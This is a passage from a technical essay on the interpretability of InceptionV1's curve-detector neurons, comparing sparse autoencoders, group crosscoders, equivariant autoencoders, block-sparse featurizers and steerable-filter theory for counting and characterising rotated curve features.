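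Other neurons split in similar ways. Neuron 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, most strongly when one side is fur, and the autoencoder divided it into a general boundary detector and one for fur, both at the same orientation. Neuron 44 in conv2d1, which Olah and colleagues could not classify, contributes to several features, including ones for brightness gradients at various orientations. So there may be whole rotated families that are hard to see in single neurons.

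### How much of the gap do the new features fill?

Gorton called the work "a very early report" and presented examples instead of a systematic survey. The plots show only some of the new curve features, and Gorton did not report their total number or the width of the remaining gaps. The closest thing to a replication is a 2026 comparison by Fel and colleagues, who also relied on tuning plots and concluded that autoencoder features fill most of the gaps left by the neurons.

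To make the claim easier to check, one could measure the strongest response of any detector at each orientation, as a fraction of that detector's maximum, and then find the lowest fraction across all orientations. In the example with seven detectors, it would be 2/9, in the middle of the gap. If the new features fill the gaps, adding them to the ten neurons should raise the lowest fraction considerably.

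Using a single branch is another limitation. Gorton had assumed that each feature would lie mostly in the branch with the most suitable kernel size, but later trained autoencoders on all the branches of mixed3b together and found that many features were spread across them. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features.

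The first autoencoder therefore probably captured most of each curve feature, but not all of it. Gorton argued that the features it found are still valid, but that others remain hidden because they are spread across branches. Some of these could fill the remaining gaps. Testing this would require the same tuning plots for features from the whole layer, but Gorton reported only how those features' weights were distributed.

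Bozoukov (2025) later examined the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, using autoencoders that covered all branches. These keep the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of using an L1 penalty. Many of the features concentrated in the 5×5 branches responded to animals, including animals facing left or right. These results support training autoencoders on whole layers, but they don't test whether the gaps in mixed3b are real.

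### Could the autoencoder have created the new features?

An autoencoder might produce a feature for an orientation in a gap even if the only neurons that respond there are the known curve detectors on either side. Suppose these two detectors are 50 degrees apart, and each responds with 10 to a curve at its preferred orientation, 6.4 to a curve 25 degrees away and 0 to a curve 50 degrees away. Their responses add up to 12.8 for a curve midway between them, but only 10 for a curve at either preferred orientation. A feature that adds the two responses, subtracts 9 and applies the ReLU would respond with 3.8 to the middle curve and 1 to the other two. Its tuning curve would look like that of a missing detector.

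Such a feature would still reflect something true about the layer, because the joint activity of the two neurons does identify the middle curve. But it would not be evidence of a hidden detector. The features that make up neuron 359 are stronger evidence, since they involve a neuron outside the family of ten. Gorton did not report how much of each gap-filling feature comes from its two neighbours.

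A related worry is that the layer might represent orientation as a continuum, which the autoencoder then cuts into pieces. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) showed in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that this can happen. They trained autoencoders on points from a circle, where no position is special. Autoencoders with more features divided the circle into smaller arcs and assigned a feature to each. The loss kept falling until there were dozens of features on the circle.

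The extra features help because they reduce the L1 penalty. If two neighbouring unit vectors are an angle δ apart, reconstructing the point on the circle midway between them takes a total activity of 1/cos(δ/2), which falls towards its minimum of 1 as the vectors get closer.

| Evenly spaced features | Angle between neighbours | Total activity at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.41 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.08 |
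| 24 | 15° | 1.01 |

The autoencoder could therefore produce regularly spaced curve features however the neurons are spaced. The same doubt applies to the curve features in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which also came from sparse autoencoders.

The circle is a special case, however, because all its points are equally far from the centre. Curves in photographs vary from faint to strong, which corresponds to varying that distance. When Michaud and colleagues let it vary between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from more than about two features per dimension, or four for a circle.

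A likely reason is that a feature with a fixed threshold can't select the same narrow arc at every strength. For example, a feature with a threshold of 0.9 responds to points of strength 1 within 26 degrees of its direction. At strength 2 it responds within 63 degrees, and at strength 0.5 it doesn't respond at all.

This result weakens the objection by making it less likely that an autoencoder would split a simple two-dimensional circle into many curve features. But it doesn't remove the objection, because ten neurons with fairly narrow tuning can represent orientation in more than two dimensions, which leaves room for more features.

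Michaud and colleagues also trained an autoencoder with 7,680 features on mixed3b. A meaningful fraction of the features had a neighbour that pointed in almost the same direction, as expected if the autoencoder had divided a continuum into separate features. These neighbours could also be duplicates. Two identical features that each supply half the activity incur the same total penalty as one feature that supplies all of it, so there is little pressure during training to remove the second. Michaud and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and they measured all features in the layer, not only those for curves.

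### Tests that could tell the difference

One test is to train several autoencoders from different random starting points and with different numbers of features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out that a continuum can have many equally good divisions, so separate runs may divide it differently. The new curve features would more likely reflect something specific in the network if they kept the same preferred orientations in every run, and would more likely be arbitrary pieces of a continuum if they shifted between runs and multiplied as the autoencoder grew.

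Bhalla and colleagues also examined which features fire together. When each feature covers a separate piece of a continuum, one tends to be silent while another is active. On artificial data, they used these patterns to group the pieces and recover the original shapes. The test would be harder to interpret for curves. A given position in a photograph usually contains at most one clear curve, so separate detectors for different orientations would also tend not to fire together.

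Training an autoencoder on the ten known neurons alone would test whether the gap-filling features depend on hidden detectors. If the same features appeared, the overlap between neighbouring neurons would be enough to explain them. If they appeared only when the autoencoder was trained on the whole layer, other neurons must contribute.

The most direct test of whether the network uses a new feature would be to remove it. One could show the network drawn circles, subtract the feature's contribution from the activity of mixed3b, and measure how much less the circle detectors in mixed4a respond to arcs at the feature's orientation. Removing an equal amount of activity in a random direction would provide a baseline. If removing the feature reduced the response much more than the baseline did, that would mean the network relies on that combination of neurons to detect curves in the gap.

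## Is a curve family many features or one feature with an angle?

There are three common ways to describe the curve family of mixed3b. In the first, the family is a list of separate features, one for each orientation the layer detects, and their similarity is an additional fact about them. In the second, the family is an orbit, the mathematical term for everything that a group of transformations can turn one object into. The layer has a single curve template, and the other features are rotated versions of it. In the third, the family is a circle, because the layer's activity moves around a closed loop in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron, as a curve turns. Orientation is then a continuous quantity that the ten neurons sample.

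All three accounts fit ten rotated copies equally well, but they predict different results when a researcher allows more detectors, for example by training a larger sparse autoencoder on the layer.

| Description | What additional detectors do | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| List | Find any remaining curve features, then turn to other things | The number of curve features |
| Orbit | Add copies of the template at new angles | The template |
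| Circle | Divide the loop into shorter pieces | The loop and the number of dimensions it occupies |

### Why more detectors need not add dimensions

The last entry in the table follows from the tuning curve. If the neurons are perfect copies, neuron j responds to a curve at orientation θ with h(θ − p_j), where p_j is its preferred orientation. Suppose h is symmetric around its peak. As a Fourier series it is

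h(θ) = c₀ + Σ_n c_n cos nθ

and therefore

h(θ − p_j) = c₀ + Σ_n c_n (cos np_j · cos nθ + sin np_j · sin nθ)

Every neuron's response is a mixture of the same waves, with a cosine and a sine for each harmonic (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on). If three harmonics describe the tuning curve well, the loop fits into six dimensions, apart from a constant shift, whether the family has ten neurons or a thousand.

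An autoencoder may still spend many features on such a loop. Michaud and colleagues treat its training as a problem of allocation. If thing i occurs in the data with frequency p_i, and the autoencoder devotes n_i features to it, the total loss is

Σ_i p_i L_i(n_i)

For something that is simply present or absent, the loss L is 1 with no feature and λ with one, where λ is the strength of the sparsity penalty. Adding a second feature doesn't reduce the loss further. For a circle, each added feature can still reduce the loss slightly.

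Suppose λ is 0.1 and a curve appears in a tenth of cases. Going from 8 to 24 evenly spaced curve features lowers the average total activity needed to rebuild a curve from about 1.055 to 1.006. That reduces the expected loss by about 0.0005, or 0.00003 per extra feature. A feature for something new reduces the loss by 0.9 times that thing's frequency. So adding more curve features reduces the loss more once each thing that still lacks a feature occurs in fewer than about one case in 30,000.

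In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, an autoencoder used most of its 100 million features to represent a single common continuous feature, and covered only 3 million different things in total. They don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way, and their results for circles of varying strength suggest that an autoencoder may stop early when splitting a continuous feature into many. But if real autoencoders do behave this way, the number of curve features they find depends partly on how common everything else in the photographs is.

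### Group crosscoders

Researchers can also look for the orbit directly by including rotation in the autoencoder's training. This method builds on the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder for several layers at once, introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024). Each crosscoder feature has one activation but a separate direction for every layer, so a researcher can follow it across layers even if the network represents it differently in each.

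Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, applied a crosscoder to mixed3b, using rotated and mirrored versions of the same image in place of different layers.

1. Make 32 versions of an ImageNet photograph: 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, and 16 mirrored versions. Together these transformations form the dihedral group of order 32.
2. Run all 32 through InceptionV1 and record the activity of mixed3b. Turn each grid of activity back, so that the same point of the picture is at the same position in every grid. Leave out positions outside a central circle, where rotation would cause trouble at the edges.
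3. Pick ten positions, favouring those with strong activity in the original photograph. Each position gives 32 blocks of 480 responses, or 15,360 numbers.
4. Train the crosscoder to predict all 15,360 numbers from the 480 that belong to the original photograph.

The crosscoder works like an ordinary sparse autoencoder, except that its output is 32 times as long as its input. Each feature's direction d_i therefore has 32 blocks, one for each rotation, and each block is the feature's contribution to the predicted activity after that rotation.

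A smaller example with invented numbers shows how to rotate a feature. It has four neurons, which detect curves that bulge right, up, left and down, and it allows only the four quarter turns.

| Feature | No turn | 90° turn | 180° turn | 270° turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-bulging curve | (9, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 9, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 9, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 9) |
| Upward-bulging curve | (0, 9, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 9, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 9) | (9, 0, 0, 0) |

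Shifting the blocks of the upper row one place to the left, with the first block moving to the end, gives the lower row, even though the two rows have nothing in common entry by entry. Rotating a feature here means shifting its blocks this way, without changing the order of the numbers inside each block. To mirror a feature, we swap the rotated half with the mirrored half and reverse the order within one of them, because a mirrored picture rotates in the opposite direction.

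Gorton scored the similarity of two features as

S_ij = max over g of cos(d_i, g·d_j)

where g runs over all 32 transformations. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the example, the plain cosine between the two features is 0, but S is 1.

Gorton then used these scores to map the features with UMAP, which places similar items near one another. The features formed clusters that largely matched the families Olah and colleagues had sorted by hand in 2020. Within the cluster for divots and corners, the features ran from angular to curved. A similar map for an ordinary sparse autoencoder also had some structure within families, including the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were less clear.

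This is a promising way to find families automatically, though Gorton judged the clusters by eye and did not report how many features landed in the right one. The comparison also favors the crosscoder, because S is designed to be unaffected by rotation, while the map for the ordinary autoencoder used the plain cosine, which separates a right-bulging curve from an upward-bulging one. Gorton describes a fairer comparison, which would record how strongly each ordinary feature responds to every transformed version of many images, then compare these records after reordering them. The records become very long, and Gorton gave no results for this approach.

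### Which rotations leave a feature unchanged?

The blocks can also reveal the symmetry of a single feature. Gorton compared each block of a feature with every other block of the same feature. The blocks for curves matched again only after 360 degrees, while those for a straight line matched after 180 degrees, or eight steps of 22.5 degrees. This agrees with the geometry of the two shapes, even though the crosscoder was not given labels for curves and lines. Gorton showed the pattern for three features of decreasing curvature, which illustrates the method but does not establish how often the expected symmetry appears.

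The symmetry determines the size of the orbit. By a standard theorem about groups, the number of different versions of a shape equals the size of the group divided by the number of transformations that leave the shape unchanged. Two of the 32 transformations preserve an arc: doing nothing, and mirroring it across its own axis. It therefore has 32 / 2 = 16 versions. A line also survives a half turn and a second reflection, which leaves 32 / 4 = 8. A circle survives everything and has only one version. (For the arc and the line, this assumes that their axes line up with the group's mirror lines.)

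The arc has sixteen orientations because Gorton chose a 22.5-degree step. A group with 10-degree steps would give it 36 versions in the same network.

The crosscoder also doesn't reduce the curve family to one feature. Its input is the activity for the unrotated photograph, so nothing makes a feature that fires for right-bulging curves also fire for upward-bulging ones, which need a separate feature. In an ideal family, all these features would contain the same 32 blocks in different orders. A researcher can see the orbit only by comparing the features afterwards.

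### One feature and a matrix

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to avoid this duplication. They argue that an ordinary sparse autoencoder needs a separate feature for each orientation because of its training objective. If a shape can appear in four orientations, an autoencoder with four features for that shape can describe any orientation by activating just one. With fewer features, it would have to combine several, making the description less sparse. In general, the sparsest solution uses one feature per shape for each transformation, which becomes impractical for large groups.

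Their equivariant sparse autoencoder separates the shape from its angle. Let ψ(x) be a network's activity for an image x, and let g be a quarter turn. The encoder learns to give the same features for all four rotated versions of x, and the decoder rebuilds the activity for the standard version. A matrix M then converts this into the activity for the version that appeared, so that after p quarter turns

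ψ(gᵖx) ≈ Mᵖψ(x)

Erdogan and Lucic trained M to minimize the average squared difference between the two sides. They initialized M as the identity matrix, which would already be correct if the network's activity were invariant.

They tested the method on synthetic images with one of eight shapes in each quarter, using two small autoencoders that compress and rebuild such images. One is convolutional and the other fully connected, and both have a 256-dimensional middle layer. They scored the predictions with R², the share of the variance that the prediction explains.

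| Prediction for the rotated image | Convolutional | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| Same activity as before the turn | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Activity multiplied by M | about 0.987 | about 0.987 |

The convolutional network's very low score for unchanged activity means that rotation changed the activity a great deal. But the same matrix predicted nearly all of that change for every image.

In an ideal curve family, M would only move each response to another neuron. But M has 256 × 256 = 65,536 adjustable entries, and its training does not favour a permutation. A high R² therefore shows that rotation acts almost linearly on the activity, but not that the network contains rotated copies. The training also does not require four quarter turns to restore the original activity (M⁴ = I), a condition Erdogan and Lucic suggest adding in later work.

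To test whether the features were useful, they trained small classifiers, called probes, on 180 yes-or-no questions about a shape's presence or about its position, orientation or both. For the convolutional network, the equivariant autoencoder's features worked best overall. They did worse on position and orientation than on presence, as expected, since the encoder learns to ignore rotation. When the probes used the rebuilt activity after multiplication by M, the equivariant autoencoder beat both an ordinary autoencoder of the same size (2,048 features) and one with 8,192 features, enough for a separate feature at each of the four orientations.

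Part of the equivariant version's gain may come from its two-layer encoder. An ordinary autoencoder with a two-layer encoder also did better than those with one layer, and it matched the equivariant version on rebuilt activity when 32 features could be active at once. Ordinary autoencoders generally described the activity more sparsely than the equivariant version for the same quality of reconstruction. So features that make it easier to answer questions about shapes may be less efficient for rebuilding the activity.

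These results are hard to carry over to InceptionV1. The small networks were trained on images in all four orientations and had to encode orientation to reconstruct them. Neither is true of InceptionV1. The method also needs p, the number of quarter turns, to choose the right power of M, and the experiment supplied it. One value per image was enough because all the shapes in an image turned together. A photograph can contain curves at many angles, so a version for curve detectors would have to infer a separate angle at each position from the activity.

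### Does the activity form a continuous loop?

A feature manifold is a feature whose possible values form a smooth shape, such as a circle or a curved surface. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, Olah suggested continuity as one sign that we should speak of a manifold instead of several separate features. For example, if a language model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that it represents time as a continuum and not only as seven separate days.

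Continuity alone is not enough to show that a curve family is one feature with an angle. InceptionV1 is a continuous function of its pixels, so slowly rotating a curve through a full turn always makes the activity trace a closed loop. The same would happen with ten detectors that had nothing in common except that each responded to some range of orientations.

Anthropic's notes also describe a stricter condition on intensity. If the representation is linear in the mathematical sense, weakening a feature should scale its activity down without changing its direction. As a curve fades, each point on the loop would then move straight towards zero, so the loop would shrink without changing shape. One could test this in mixed3b by drawing the same curves at several contrasts and checking whether the loops differ only in size. The condition is unlikely to hold exactly because, with the ReLU and the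 bias, a weak enough curve may not activate some neurons at all.

Gorton's paper on group crosscoders mentions evidence that curve features form a manifold, but it cites a social media post for this and does not present the evidence. The most detailed results on manifolds come from other kinds of networks. Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements for days of the week, temperatures, ages and colours in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model. When they changed the model's activity in small steps from the typical activity for Wednesday to that for Thursday, the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly, so the points in between also affected what the model did.

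*The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, illustrates the same idea with a small image model that predicts the next frame of a simulation of a car driving between hills. The model's activity for different positions of the car lay along a curve. When the researchers moved the activity along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, some of the images in between were garbled.

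The ideal family of eight curve detectors, spaced 45 degrees apart, illustrates the difference between these two paths. As before, a detector's response is 9 at its preferred orientation and 2 when the curve is 45 degrees away.

| Preferred orientation | 315° | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve at 0° | 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Curve at 90° | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Average of the two rows above | 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
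| Curve at 45° | 0 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The average of two curves' activations looks like two faint curves in the same place, while a real curve at 45 degrees mostly activates the detector in the middle. To rotate a curve inside the network, one would have to follow the loop, changing several detectors' activations together. One could insert the averaged pattern and the real curve's pattern into mixed3b and compare how the circle detectors in mixed4a respond.

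### How autoencoders divide a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a small fixed group of features describes every point, like a set of coordinate axes. In shattering, each feature covers its own small region. Dilution lies in between, with overlapping features that cover regions of different sizes.

They trained autoencoders with 512 features on artificial 128-dimensional data, where each example was a sum of points from a few known manifolds. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best when about four features could be active at once. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared features, and with more, many redundant features fired for each point. The number of features that describe one manifold therefore depends on how many the researcher allows to be active at once.

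Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports mostly dilution in language models. For example, in Llama's representation of temperature, one feature fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat, at opposite ends of the same curve. The curve features in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* look closer to shattering, because the ones it plots respond to particular ranges of orientation.

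Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model from physics to regroup the pieces by which features fire together. The model gives each pair of features a coupling, which is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend not to. Groups of strongly coupled features are candidates for a single manifold.

This method recovered known manifolds in Llama and found new ones. One contained words that roughly rhyme with "-ore". The automatic labels for its 23 autoencoder features included words beginning with "Hor", the prefix "Port" and a legal term for parties to a case, but none mentioned rhyme. Group crosscoders would not help here, because a researcher has to specify the transformation in advance and no obvious operation turns one rhyme into another. They have an advantage for curves because their blocks give the rotation that relates two features, whereas a coupling gives only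 the strength and sign of the association.

### One block for every orientation

Fel and colleagues went further in 2026 and changed the autoencoder so that a manifold could be a single unit. Their block-sparse featurizer sorts its directions into groups, called blocks, and keeps only the blocks with the most activity. In the version they used on InceptionV1, the directions in a block are at right angles to one another. If the rows of D_g are these directions, the block's values are

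z_g = γ x D_gᵀ

where x is the layer's activity and γ is a single learned scale. The length of z_g gives the strength of the feature, and its direction gives the variant. An ideal two-dimensional block for curves of strength a and orientation θ would have z_g = (a cos θ, a sin θ). Its length would be a at every angle, so this is quite literally one feature with an angle.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun allowed each block 16 dimensions. One block was active for drawn curves at every orientation, and its activity formed a connected loop. They conclude from this that both neurons and autoencoder features give a fragmented view of one continuous space.

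The block's loop was more complicated than a plain circle. Its first harmonic, which repeats after 360 degrees, accounted for 59% of the variation as the curve turned. The second and third, which repeat after 180 and 120 degrees, accounted for 18% and 12%. Any periodic response, even a noisy one, can be written as a sum of harmonics, so the researchers checked that the higher ones weren't noise. They passed an artificial response, made of the first harmonic plus random noise of matching strength, through the same block. Each higher harmonic accounted for about 0.04% of the variation, hundreds of times less than in the real data.

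This rules out noise, but it doesn't rule out a list of separate detectors, which would also produce higher harmonics. Suppose all the detectors have the same tuning curve, which falls in a straight line from its peak to zero 45 degrees away. This is a rough version of the range that Cammarata and colleagues measured for one neuron. With w = π/4 for 45 degrees, the share of the n-th harmonic is proportional to

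(sin(nw/2) / (nw/2))⁴

The preferred orientations and the number of detectors drop out of this formula.

| Harmonic | InceptionV1's raw response | Fel and colleagues' block | Separate identical detectors, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 59% | 42% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% | 30% |
| 3 | 17% | 12% | 17% |
| 4 | 7% | 7% | 8% |

The calculated shares are close to those of the raw response, so the harmonics are about what one would expect from ordinary curve detectors that are rotated copies of each other. They are not evidence that the family is one feature with an angle rather than many features.

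The size of the block raises a similar doubt, because a 16-dimensional block has room for the axes of all ten neurons. It could be active at every orientation simply because it contains every detector. The block works, but that doesn't tell us whether later layers use the ten responses as a single quantity.

Stronger support would come from showing that blocks describe the activity more compactly. Fel and colleagues measured this in DINOv3, a later vision model, by counting the bits needed to transmit its activity at a fixed accuracy. Blocks of two to four dimensions needed fewer bits than single directions. They did not report the same comparison for the curves in InceptionV1. They also altered an image generator's pictures by changing the activity inside blocks, which is evidence that blocks can be useful for controlling a model's output, but they did not do this with the curve block.

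### How many curve features are there?

The answer depends on the method and its settings.

| Method | Number of curve features |
|---|---|
| Neurons in mixed3b | 10 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | Varies with its size and sparsity penalty |
| Group crosscoder | One family, with 16 possible orientations at steps of 22.5 degrees |
| Block-sparse featurizer | One block, with 89% of its variation in six dimensions |

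For overlapping copies, one can describe the same activity by listing which detectors respond and how strongly, or by giving the curve's orientation as a position on a circle. If every position counted as a feature, there would be infinitely many features, as Anthropic points out in its notes. A finite count requires a rule for how far apart two orientations must be to count as different features, and nothing in the network determines that rule.

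A list of features leaves out how they relate to each other. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* makes this point with the days of the week, which language models arrange in order around a circle. Someone who knew only that there were seven features, one for each day, would not know about the circle. Similarly, the description "ten curve detectors" leaves out their preferred orientations and the fact that they share a tuning curve.

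If we treat the curve family as a list of features, a gap is a missing feature, but if we treat it as one feature with an angle, a gap is a range of angles where the activity is weak or changes little as the curve turns, which leaves later layers with less information about the angle. We can measure this kind of gap without deciding how many features there are. This also makes comparisons between networks fairer, because a network with eight broadly tuned curve detectors might represent orientation as precisely as one with twelve narrowly tuned detectors.

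## Do the rotated copies waste neurons?

If two neurons gave the same response to every image, we could delete one and add its outgoing weights to the other's without changing the network's output. Rotated copies are not duplicates in this sense, because they respond to curves at different orientations. They mostly carry different information, but their weights repeat one pattern, and the network has to learn that pattern from photographs separately for each neuron.

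### Removing one detector

An idealised family makes it easy to calculate how much the detectors overlap. Suppose ten detectors are exactly 36 degrees apart, and each has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) tuning curve with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. A curve d degrees from a detector's preferred orientation then produces this fraction of the detector's maximum response:

h(d) = exp(−d² / (2 × 25²))

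Both the spacing and the width are illustrative; they aren't measurements of InceptionV1.

| Preferred orientation | −72° | −36° | 0° | 36° | 72° | Total for all detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve at 0° | 0.02 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 1.74 |
| Curve at 18° | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 1.74 |
| Curve at 0°, with the 0° detector removed | 0.02 | 0.35 | – | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

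Removing a detector reduces the strongest response to a curve at 0 degrees from 1 to 0.35 and the total response by more than half.

A later layer could work out the missing response exactly by subtraction only if every curve had the same strength. The ten responses would then always add up to 1.74, and the missing one would be 1.74 minus the sum of the other nine. But curves in photographs range from faint to strong. For a half-strength curve at 0 degrees, the other nine responses add up to only 0.37, so the subtraction gives 1.37 instead of 0.5. On a blank patch, it gives 1.74 instead of 0.

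A weighted sum without the constant works equally well at every strength, but it isn't very accurate. If all orientations are equally common, the best weighted sum of the other nine responses fails to account for 21% of the missing detector's mean squared response.

More complicated calculations can do better. Without noise, the responses of the two neighbours determine both the angle and the strength of a single curve, since their ratio depends only on the angle. With noise, the loss can be measured by Fisher information, which depends on how steep the tuning curves are. If all the detectors are equally noisy, removing the 0-degree detector doesn't reduce the information about the angle of a curve at 0 degrees, because the detector's tuning curve is flat at its peak. For a curve 25 degrees away, where the tuning curve is steepest, the information falls by 57%. Removing the detector therefore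 weakens the layer's signal at 0 degrees and makes the layer less precise about the angle of curves on either side.

Real detectors at this spacing might overlap less. *Curve Detectors* reports that the pre-ReLU response of 3b:379 is near zero for curves about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation, where the idealised detector still gives 20% of its maximum. But the real spacing is uneven, so the neurons closest together overlap more and would be the most redundant, while those next to the large gaps would be the least redundant.

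The gaps in the family suggest that it may be too small rather than too large. If the network uses the gap-filling features described in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, it represents curves with more than the ten neurons.

The network can also save neurons through superposition. *Zoom In* describes a neuron in the later layer mixed4c that detects cars. The next layer has no pure car detector and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues believe that this frees neurons for more important tasks, and that it works as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. Curves at different orientations also seldom appear in the same place, yet ten orientations have neurons mostly to themselves. This suggests that the separate neurons aren't wasted, but the evidence is weak because training doesn't necessarily find the most efficient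 arrangement.

### How many copies does one tuning curve need?

Work on image filters from the early 1990s offers a way to count how many rotated copies are needed. Many programs apply an oriented filter, such as an edge filter, at a large number of angles. Freeman and Adelson (1991) showed in *The design and use of steerable filters* how to get the response at any angle by combining the outputs of a few fixed filters.

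Freeman (1992), in *Steerable Filters and Local Analysis of Image Structure*, starts with a filter that measures how brightness changes from left to right:

G⁰ = −2x · exp(−(x² + y²))

A quarter turn gives

G⁹⁰ = −2y · exp(−(x² + y²))

and the filter at any other angle θ is a weighted sum of the two:

G^θ = cos θ · G⁰ + sin θ · G⁹⁰

Filtering is linear, so the responses combine with the same weights as the filters, and we can compute the rotated filter's response without applying it. If the two filters respond to a patch with 6 and 8, the filter at 30 degrees would respond with 0.87 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 ≈ 9.2.

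More selective filters need more basis filters, as these fixed filters are called. For the second derivative of the same bell-shaped function, Freeman uses three, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, with the weights

k_j(θ) = (1 + 2 cos 2(θ − θ_j)) / 3

where θ_j is the angle of basis filter j. At 30 degrees, the weights are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3.

A theorem gives the minimum number in general. Write the filter as a sum of waves around its centre,

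f(r, φ) = Σ_n a_n(r) e^{inφ}

where r is the distance from the centre and φ is the direction. The minimum number of basis filters equals the number of values of n, positive and negative, for which a_n isn't zero. A filter that varies as cos φ needs two, for n = 1 and n = −1. Adding a constant makes it three, and a filter that varies as cos³ φ needs four.

The same count applies to tuning curves, because rotating a detector shifts its tuning curve. The constant part takes one linear component, and each harmonic takes two, a cosine and a sine. For a Gaussian tuning curve, the strength of harmonic n relative to the constant part falls as

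exp(−n²s² / 2)

where s is the standard deviation in radians. With s = 25 degrees, or 0.436 radians, this gives:

| Harmonic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative strength | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

A Gaussian has infinitely many harmonics, so no finite number of copies can reproduce it exactly at every angle. Keeping the constant and the first four harmonics takes nine components and leaves an error of at most 5% of the maximum response. Adding the fifth harmonic brings the total to eleven components and reduces the error to under 2%. Ten evenly spaced detectors can represent the constant, four full harmonics and one of the two waves in the fifth.

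One can also ask how well a weighted sum of the existing detectors imitates an extra detector halfway between two of them. In the idealised family, the results are:

| Detectors | Share of the mean squared response that the best weighted sum misses |
|---|---|
| 6, evenly spaced | 19% |
| 8, evenly spaced | 4% |
| 9, evenly spaced | 2% |
| 10, evenly spaced | 0.6% |
| 10 with one removed, imitating the missing one | 21% |

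These figures assume no noise. A layer that had learned nine evenly spaced detectors would be nearly as good as one with ten, but deleting one of the ten without moving the others leaves a gap as bad as those between six evenly spaced detectors. Removing a neuron from a trained network is therefore not a test of how many neurons the network would have needed if it had learned to do without that one.

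By this measure, ten neurons are not obviously too many, though eight might be enough if later layers tolerate an error of a few percent. The real tuning curves may need more detectors than the Gaussian ones. In Fel and colleagues' measurements, the first four harmonics made up 94% of the variation in InceptionV1's raw response to drawn curves, compared with 99% in the idealised family. *Deformable kernels for early vision* uses singular value decomposition to find the best approximation to a family of filters with a small number of basis functions. Applying the same decomposition to recorded responses of the ten neurons would give a more direct estimate of how many components they need.

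### Where the count stops applying

Steering is exact for linear filters, but a curve detector's response comes from several layers with ReLUs between them, so a weighted sum of two detectors' kernels generally doesn't produce the detector for an angle between theirs. A response that the ReLU cuts off sharply at zero also has more high harmonics than a smooth Gaussian.

The count is still informative about the next layer, because each neuron there starts by taking a weighted sum of the ten responses. But it doesn't determine how many neurons the network needs. The next layer applies its own ReLU and can combine the results further, so it could recover an angle that no weighted sum gives directly. For a single clean curve, two numbers are enough to specify the strength and angle.

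The ReLU can also raise the number of neurons needed. Cosine and sine waves are negative for half of each cycle, but a neuron's output after a ReLU can't be negative. If a layer stored the positive and negative halves of every wave in separate neurons, four harmonics and a constant would take 17 neurons instead of nine. The layer could avoid this by adding enough of the constant to each wave to keep it positive. Overlapping copies don't have this problem because their responses are never negative.

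Two numbers are also not enough when a patch contains more than one curve. Suppose a layer stores only a cos θ and a sin θ, and sums each value across the curves in the patch. Equally strong curves at 0 and 180 degrees then cancel out, leaving the same activity as a blank patch. With ten detectors, both curves remain visible. Freeman describes a similar problem with edges. Broadly tuned filters give misleading results at corners and junctions, so most researchers used narrowly tuned filters there, which require more basis filters.

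A redundant representation can be useful even when the filters are linear. Freeman's steerable pyramid, which splits an image into four orientations at several scales, contains 5⅓ times as many numbers as the image has pixels. Freeman says this makes the pyramid less efficient but more convenient for many tasks.

### Do the weights have a shorter description?

A 5×5 kernel has 25 weights, so connecting four early detectors to four full ones takes 16 kernels, or 400 weights. If the circuit follows the rotational symmetry exactly, the 16 kernels are rotated copies of just four, and 100 weights are enough to specify them. With ten detectors in each layer, the symmetry reduces 100 kernels to ten, and 2,500 weights to about 250. This is approximate because the pixel grid doesn't allow exact 36-degree rotations. In general, n detectors in each layer have 25n² weights between them, and the symmetry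 reduces these to 25n, a factor of n fewer.

Mirror symmetry could shorten the description further, since an arc looks the same when reflected across its axis. In the example with four detectors, two of the four basic kernels would be symmetric, with 15 independent weights each, and the other two would be mirror images of each other. The total would fall from 100 weights to 55. Researchers haven't measured how closely the curve circuit follows either symmetry, so these numbers are lower limits for an ideal circuit.

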